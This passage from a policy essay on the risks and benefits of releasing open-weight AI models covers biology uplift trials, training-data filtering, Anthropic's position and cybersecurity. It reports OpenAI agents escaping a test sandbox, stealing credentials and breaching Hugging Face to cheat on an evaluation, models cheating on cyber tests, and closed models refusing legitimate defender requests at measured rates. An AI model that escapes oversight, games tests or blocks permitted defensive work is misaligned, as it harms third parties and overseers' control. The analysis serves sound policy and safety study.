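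The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies hosting an open model could help its developer watch for abuse, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. A closed provider can monitor how people use its model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who used Claude for biology research it considered risky. Gounder, a doctor, worries that no law required Anthropic to do this.

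People can also weaken or remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer can't put them back.

These three facts matter most when a few users could do great harm. Suppose ten million people use a model and ten of them, or one in a million, want to kill strangers. The benefit to everyone else easily outweighs the harm if the model only helps those ten write threatening letters, but it might not if the model could help one of them start an epidemic. A closed provider would have the same ten users, but it would have some chance of noticing them.

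That chance is far from certain. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although these ways had become harder to find. Closed weights can also leak. Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay from before the 2024 US election, lists break-ins and leaks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and calls closed source "a myth". A leak is as permanent as a release, so a developer that keeps weights closed has to guard them well. If the model is dangerous, though, risking a leak is still better than releasing the weights.

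### What a release adds

None of this shows that a particular release is harmful. That depends on its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both terms take existing models, tools and defences into account. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. The analyst names a specific threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of that harm already happens and what protects against it. Next, the analyst asks what risk open models add and how easily society could defend against that added risk, and finally states the assumptions. When the researchers applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased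 the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of marginal risk varied a great deal with the threat. They found considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people, but noted that much of the information about dangerous viruses was already on the internet and that two early studies had found no significant advantage from using a language model.

#### A hypothetical four-month delay

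The baseline matters most when a rival is close behind. In an example with invented figures, a developer has a model better than any the public can download, and expects another company to publish an equally capable open-weight model in four months, whatever the developer decides. Honest users would gain $50 million a month from having the weights now, so withholding them costs those users $200 million but prevents four months of added harm.

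| Added harm from the release | Expected harm per month | Net result of a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| More fraud | $5 million | $180 million worse |
| A pandemic costing $10 trillion, with a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 per month | $10 million | $160 million worse |
| The same pandemic, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per month | $1 billion | $3.8 billion better |

For the pandemic, delaying publication is worthwhile only if the chance is higher than 1 in 200,000 per month, so a small difference in people's estimates can reverse the decision. No experiment can measure a probability that small, which helps explain why informed people disagree so strongly about the same model.

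The value of a four-month delay also depends on how long defenders need. In its work on cyberattacks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models, which it calls "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems. If defenders need three months to close the weakness that the model exposes, the delay prevents nearly all the harm. But if a defence takes three years to build, the delay only shortens the dangerous period from 36 months to 32.

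The assumption about the rival may be wrong, too. If the rival's model is closed, it doesn't count as equal, because the rival could still cut off abusers. The rival might also wait if the first developer waits. If it is equally likely to publish after four months or twelve, the expected delay is eight months instead of four, which doubles both the benefit and the harm of withholding. If the first developer publishes because the rival is about to, the rival can use the same excuse.

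#### Many small steps

The main criticism of marginal risk as a rule for deciding on releases is that small increases add up without anyone deciding to accept the total. Twelve releases that each raise the risk by 10% will more than triple it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio and Clare, compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. It recommends that companies or regulators first set the level of risk they are willing to tolerate, then measure each release against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparisons between a developer's new open-weight model and its previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

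Marginal risk is still a useful measure despite this criticism. Comparing a new model with existing ones shows what one developer can change by withholding a single release. The comparison can't show whether the overall level of danger is acceptable, and no single developer can settle that question.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* decides how much testing a release needs by comparing the model with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier would get the most intensive tests and outside audits, while models well below it would need only simple checks. This saves small developers a lot of work, but the frontier moves, so a model well below it in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model that exists now. Testing for a fixed list of dangerous abilities would catch such a model.

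### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

The case for open weights is hardest to make in biology, because a single successful attack could harm people everywhere. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with doctorates on questions in biology and chemistry. It is less clear how much this ability helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real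 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

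The range is wide because so few people finished. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from those models but weak evidence against a moderate one. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately. But participants could not ask a friend for help or carry on for a year, as a real attacker might.

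#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If this fully explained the result, better models might not change much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a good adviser could settle without touching any equipment. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination in their last attempt.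 Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, about twice what the earlier count implied.

Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness began with bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. However, the 41% may overstate the novices' ability, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their hands-on work. Better advice on one step also doesn't prove that more people would finish. Testing that would require repeating the trial with current models.

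*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, draws on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience to argue that basic skills may be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse, so society shouldn't count on inexperience for protection. This is expert judgement, not a measurement, but the trial gives it some support. Cell growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners, was the task in which more than half of them succeeded even without AI.

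#### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

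The comparison with experts was somewhat unequal, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were small, everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. More importantly, answering a question correctly does not show that someone could make an experiment work. Still, the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so people who learn to use AI better could gain more. And 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from closed models despite their safeguards, which reduces the advantage that a closed service has over open weights.

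The two studies suggest that models from 2025 could give beginners much of the knowledge they lack, but rarely enough help to complete the practical work. Neither study tested trained biologists, who need less help and may be able to do more with it. In a post about lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) says that studies of expert teams would be substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

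### Testing open models

The novices in both studies used closed models, but the results now matter for open ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model the novices used. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore download a model that is probably more capable than the ones in the trial, and no published trial shows how much it would help them.

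CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai, which developed the model, had published no safeguard results of its own. CAISI's test measures whether a model answers and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gives wrong advice, as those in the laboratory trial sometimes did, could therefore score as badly as a dangerous one. CAISI also left the model's built-in safeguards in place, so a determined person could get at least as much from it as the test did.

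If people can remove an open-weight model's refusals, testing what it knows and can do without them is more informative than testing whether it refuses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that even a good comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model. It cites DeepSeek's R1 as a model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical once someone got past its safeguards.

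The laboratory trial was also slow. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and the AI companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its provider can tighten the safeguards. METR says this reasoning does not hold for releases that nobody can reverse. A developer of open weights would need the trial results before publishing, when it has the strongest commercial reasons not to wait.

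### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Safeguards that people can remove are usually a layer of training on top of a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers might do better by preventing the model from ever learning it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with most of the documents about biology useful for both medicine and weapons removed. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of warning terms. In one version, a second program then read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back the harmless ones. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

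The filtered models did worse on questions about sensitive biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the effect lasted through up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that it finds in its prompt, for instance from a web search. Agent frameworks exist largely to put outside material into the prompt, so filtering protects a plain chatbot better than it protects an agent. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood every attack. Their models were also weak. They stopped training once the unfiltered version scored 50% on a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, so the experiment can't show what a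 frontier model would work out from the harmless biology left in its training data.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone. A vaccine researcher needs some of the same virology as an attacker. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to keep such knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The project is a collaboration between AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic. Alongside the core of each layer, it adds a small module for every sensitive subject:

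output = *core* + *m*₁*E*₁ + *m*₂*E*₂ + …

Here *E*₁ might be the module for virology and *E*₂ the one for cybersecurity, and each *m* is either 1 or 0. When the model trains on a virology paper, the algorithm always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, so setting *m*₁ to 0 after training removes the module and most of that knowledge. A single training run can produce many versions of the model, so a developer could publish the core and offer the full model to approved laboratories through a closed service.

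In tests of models with 800 million parameters and four subjects, the modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the total training. It did better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject label. To compare the methods, Roland and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text on a removed subject, and how much training an ordinary model needed to predict it equally well. The ordinary model needed 60% of its full training to match the modular model and 85% to match the filtered model, whose filter had let the unlabelled documents through.

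The 60 per cent figure overstates what the model still knows about viruses, a subject it is supposed to have lost, because much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is plain scientific English. Predicting text is therefore an indirect measure of danger, and nobody has yet tested whether a person would get less practical help from such a model.

It is also unclear whether the separation would hold in much larger models. The largest modular model had 5 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would weaken the separation, and some subjects may overlap too much for any method to separate. Still, both projects offer a safeguard that open developers have lacked, one that is at least partly in the weights themselves. The drawback is that a small vaccine laboratory would have to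 ask someone for access to the missing part.

### Anthropic's position

In a July 2026 post setting out Anthropic's view, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers.

Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI, has little to do with open weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned. Open weights may make this worse, whichever country they come from, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. Amodei doesn't think banning American companies from using Chinese models would help, since the people to worry about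 are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Biology is Amodei's main example of why wide access might not favour defenders. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Defending a population takes years even when things go well, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If both sides get the same model on the same day, the attacker may finish first. Amodei presents this as a worry, not an established fact, and says that rigorous tests should settle it.

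The post asks for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should stop large-scale distillation of American models by companies in China.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions modular training as a promising way to reduce it. The rules would have to apply worldwide, including in China. Amodei thinks this may be possible because the Chinese government also has reason to fear biological weapons.

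Axios reported that critics, including David Sacks, see a commercial motive in Anthropic's proposals. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the security argument is sound and that the exemption for small developers is a real attempt to answer this accusation, but that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. A rich company can also afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can.

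Mishcon de Reya's main objection is that closed weights only delay misuse. Abilities spread, thieves steal models, and determined states get what they want, so society should prepare for attackers who have the best tools. That is probably right about the long run, but the objection is weaker in biology, where defenders are short of time. If a vaccine programme takes three years, delaying the possibility of an attack by another year would help a great deal, especially if governments spend that year preparing.

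The proposal for equal tests does not settle whether open and closed models should face the same limits. If an open and a closed model got the same worrying score, the closed provider could release its model with filters, watch how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. The open developer could do none of this. A single limit would therefore either block a closed model that its provider could manage or allow an open one that nobody could. A fair rule could use the same test for both but set a stricter limit for the open model, though open developers would understandably see this as a penalty for openness.

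Tests also can't settle as much as Amodei hopes. The largest laboratory trial so far couldn't reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, but the decision in the hypothetical example depended on whether a chance was above or below 1 in 200,000 a month. Testing can identify models that are clearly too weak to matter and some that are clearly dangerous. For those in between, someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before releasing a model that can't be recalled.

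### The Photoshop analogy

Given that uncertainty, Nous Research favours release. In its essay, it asks readers to imagine that in 2012 only Adobe and a few others had been able to use the image editor Photoshop, because of worries about fakes. It argues that far more people would then have believed doctored pictures, and a forger could have framed anyone for a crime. Because everyone had the program, everyone learned that pictures can be faked. Nous Research concludes that only "widespread awareness" prepares people for technologies that change society.

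There is a good argument that wide access to AI helps protect people from deception. A faked photograph or cloned voice does most of its damage when the audience doesn't know such fakes are possible. Learning to doubt them takes little effort, and each person who does so makes the next fraud less effective. People also learn faster from trying a tool than from a warning. The same reasoning applies to much of what language models produce, such as invented news stories and letters from nonexistent lawyers.

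However, a fake sexual picture of a classmate can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake, so awareness does little to reduce the harm. People with some skill had long been able to make such pictures in Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models made this easy for people with no skill, and that the models would run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Wide access therefore increased the harm. The researchers thought it was more realistic to act against models built specifically for this purpose, and against the spread of the pictures, than to try to withdraw the general models.

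The comparison with fake pictures fails almost completely in biology, because knowing that someone could engineer a virus doesn't make anyone immune to it. Protection comes from vaccines, clean air, early detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, all of which take money and organisation. People also learned about fake pictures from thousands of small deceptions that did limited damage, but learning about engineered viruses through repeated attacks would be far more harmful.

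On biology, Nous Research separately argues that search engines and books already contain the dangerous information, and that language models are no more likely to produce bioterrorists than celebrity cookbooks are to produce great chefs. The laboratory trial gives this some support, since 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks. But a model, unlike a cookbook, can look at a photograph of a failed attempt and explain what went wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues use nearly the same comparison and accept that written instructions alone won't make an expert, but they worry that repeated feedback from a model could make a novice good enough.

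The analogy also doesn't fully support Nous Research's case for open weights. Adobe sold Photoshop without the source code, and the public still learned about fakes by using the program and seeing what others did with it. People can learn about AI in the same way from a cheap closed chatbot. Like an open-weight model, Photoshop in 2012 ran on people's own computers, where Adobe couldn't watch what they made, but that was acceptable because society could tolerate the worst thing anyone was likely to make with it.

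## Whether wide access helps cyber defenders or attackers

If wide access to AI protects people anywhere, it should do so in cybersecurity, because a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within a day, whereas a vaccine programme takes years. The signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights think it does. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote when he shared the letter that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", Forlini reported. Amodei replied for Anthropic that it was "at least as likely" that wide access would help attackers more.

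### What the claim requires

Advocates argue that attackers will get strong AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that defenders can't rely on closed models, which may refuse legitimate security work. The case for open weights depends on this second point, because a closed model that never refused such work would serve most defenders just as well.

Even then, equal access favours defenders only if they adopt the models as fast as attackers do, repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and get the repairs to small organisations with no security staff. A simple formula shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a defender and an attacker both search a widely used program for the same flaw:

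days exposed = (*D* + *R*) − (*A* + *H*)

*D* is the number of days the defender needs to find the flaw, and *R* is the time needed to write and install the repair. *A* is the time the attacker needs to find the flaw and build an attack. *H* is the defender's head start, if the defender gets the model first. When the result is zero or less, the repair arrives before the attack. The figures in the table are invented.

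| Situation | *D* | *R* | *A* | *H* | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 60 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Both find flaws ten times faster | 6 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 46 |
| Repairs also take half the time | 6 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| Repairs take 50 days, but defenders have a four-month head start | 6 | 50 | 10 | 120 | None |
| Same head start, but the owner takes 200 days to repair | 6 | 200 | 10 | 120 | 76 |

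In the second row, AI speeds up both searches equally, but exposure grows more than fourfold because repairs take as long as before. A head start protects only the owners who install repairs promptly.

The formula describes flaws in software that people already use. Developers can also find and fix flaws in new code before they publish it, so attackers never see them. Over several years this could favour defenders, provided they check code as fast as AI writes it, which OpenClaw's maintainers have struggled to do.

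### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated an AI-led attack on its systems. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents taking a test.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters on its public service and with models that refused less than usual, because it wanted to know the most they could do. An internal research prototype did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox without direct internet access. In the technical report it published in August, OpenAI gives this sequence:

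- *8 July.* Agents began using an unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.
- *10 July.* An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents.
- *11–13 July.* Agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.
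- *16 July.* Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- *19 July.* A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.
- *20 July.* OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, which linked the two investigations.
- *21 July.* OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

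According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The company then wanted AI agents to go through the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events to establish the timeline and identify which credentials the attacker had touched. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers blocked them because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

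Hugging Face switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The first announcement didn't name the closed models, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". This implies that they did some of it.

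Some accounts give GLM-5.2 too much credit. In the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, Shen (2026) credits the model with stopping the attack. Hugging Face credits it only with the forensic analysis, and according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), that analysis came after the security team had contained the intrusion.

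The other dispute is about when OpenAI knew its agents were involved. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. Reuters then reported that OpenAI hadn't connected its agents to the attack until several days after it ended. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" without identifying them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's August report supports Reuters on the timing, since it dates the discovery to 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

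OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package program, and two days later they restarted the tests with new restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward for succeeding.

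The Record notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face hadn't turned to an open model. OpenAI's alert on 19 July would probably have led it to investigate its agents anyway. But knowing which credentials the attacker had taken helped Hugging Face connect the cases, and it had used GLM-5.2 partly to find that out.

The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model released a month earlier was good enough to take over the work. It doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face had its own servers and engineers who knew how to run a large model, which most victims of an attack lack. The agents didn't need open weights either, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards from its own closed models. OpenAI says the protections on its public service would have detected the activity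 as unsafe, but a criminal running an open-weight model could leave such protections out.

Hugging Face concludes from its experience that defenders should test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says this experience "is not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. SANS, which trains security staff, also advises preparing in advance and warns that asking a provider for an exception is no substitute for a tested model. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a Hugging Face guide, explains how to set one up, though a small firm may struggle to find a server and someone to maintain it.

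### How often models refuse defenders

The best count of how often language models refuse to help cyber defenders comes from a competition in which American student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to models during the event. All were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

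The rate depended heavily on the task and the wording.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| Any request with words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Any request without such words | 11.2% |

Students who explained that they were authorised defenders were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). Those students may have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues resubmitted the refused requests without the explanations, and the group's overall refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Models may have learned to associate the explanation with deception because attackers often pretend to be authorised.

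These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, which raises its refusal figures. The study recorded no refusals for log analysis, unlike Hugging Face's experience, probably because Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack code.

Refusals are a bigger obstacle for agents than for people, who can rephrase a question. If each request had a 12.2% chance of refusal, an agent that made ten requests would meet at least one refusal about 73% of the time. In practice, refusals cluster around certain tasks, so some jobs would run smoothly and others would stop repeatedly. An open-weight model can refuse too, as Llama did, but its users, including attackers, can retrain it not to.

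### Early access for selected defenders

A developer can also give defenders a head start by sharing its strongest model only with them. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and others would soon build equally capable models. Anthropic restricted access so that defenders could repair important software first.

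The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding hospitals and suppliers of power and water, according to mythos.one's summary of the announcement.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical by 22 May, and checking, reporting and repairing flaws now limits progress. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by that date. Only 97 of those, or 6%, had a confirmed repair.

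That early count leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. It still resembles the second row of the invented table, where AI speeds up the search but people make repairs at their old pace. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs installed.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it suspicious that so few flaws had been repaired and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, keeping Mythos from the public gained defenders little time, because attackers could use other models.

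OpenAI's broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a later expansion to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, along with a model that refuses less security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced that model's successor in May. Most members use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, while a smaller group subject to stricter checks gets the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. The service still blocks requests to steal credentials, spread malware or break into other people's systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

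Vetting could solve much of the refusal problem without releasing any weights, but only for defenders who have already joined. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the attack. If a company that hosts much of the world's open AI hadn't joined beforehand, a dental practice or a town council is unlikely to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products, so a dental practice might still get some protection indirectly, from a supplier it already pays. Volunteers who maintain a small open-source program receive reports of flaws, but they may have neither the model nor the time to deal with them.

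Defenders selected for access can also lose it. When the US government's June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter calling for a reversal. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and complained of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). An open-weight model on a defender's own server would have kept working.

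### How capable open models are at hacking

Defenders who get a powerful model first keep their head start only until attackers can download one as good. Open models trail closed ones by several months in cybersecurity overall, but the gap is smaller for some tasks. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials were alarmed by a report in which the model identified security flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws in tests. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could also show how to exploit that one flaw. Anthropic says the episode involved none of the special abilities of its Mythos models, so the tests aren't evidence that Kimi matches those abilities.

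Stegmüller likewise reports in *GLM-5.2* that the model is about as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at finding vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw in a given piece of code is a shorter job than breaking into a company, which takes many steps in unfamiliar systems. The overall lag probably reflects weaker performance on that harder work.

Cybersecurity test scores also need checking, because a model may get a high score by finding the answers instead of solving the tasks. AISI says that every model it has tested has tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat. Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. David Sacks publicised a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this is one user's account.

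Attackers can tolerate an unreliable model better than most users can. An agent that files invoices has to get every step right, while an intruder can fail thousands of times if nobody notices. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack achieved nothing, but the agents got in because they could try many paths and quickly replace the ones that failed. An open model that is months behind the best models may therefore be good enough against a poorly defended target.

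Criminals already use AI agents in attacks. On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an intrusion in which an AI agent appeared to do the work after the initial break-in, according to Zero Hunt. The attacker copied a database in less than an hour. OpenAI expects criminals to build groups of agents like the one that escaped from its test, and to make them more sophisticated. In its cybersecurity action plan, the company also predicts that the strongest hacking abilities won't stay within a few American laboratories for long.

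Faster attacks make ordinary precautions more important, including some that don't require a frontier model. The intruders at Hugging Face worked over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day. SANS recommends planting fake passwords and fake systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones and reveal themselves by using them.

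### When defenders come out ahead

Wide access helps defenders most when they control the software and can update it quickly. A company that runs its own website can use an open model to find a flaw in the code, fix it that afternoon and protect every visitor at once. Open weights also help defenders investigate an attack when the data is confidential and a closed model may refuse. Hugging Face's advice to keep a tested open model ready is sound for these defenders.

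Wide access helps attackers more where security flaws are fixed slowly or not at all. A clinic may depend on equipment whose manufacturer has closed, and a family may never update its router. A better model does little for these owners if no fix exists or they don't know they need one. Attackers could use the first open-weight model with a new hacking ability to do lasting damage to such systems.

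This makes early access to the strongest models a reasonable policy while open models are behind, but its value depends on flaws being repaired. If a programme finds 10,000 flaws and only a few hundred are repaired before attackers catch up, attackers can still exploit the rest. Paying maintainers and helping small organisations install updates would do more for them than admitting another large company to the programme.

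Even if wide access favoured defenders in software, that result wouldn't carry over to biology. A software company can copy a repair to every customer at almost no cost, and it can attack its own systems as often as it likes to check that the repair works. Vaccine doses have to be manufactured and given to each person, and developers can't infect people as freely to test them. A hacked company can also often restore its files from a backup, but deaths that occur before a vaccine arrives can't be reversed.

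## Options between open release and closed service

Early access for cyber defenders is one of several arrangements between publishing a model's weights and selling only a closed service. Others differ in when the public gets the weights, who pays for access, or who owns the computers. Developers and governments can combine these arrangements, but each provides only part of what advocates of wide access want.

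### Structured access and identity checks

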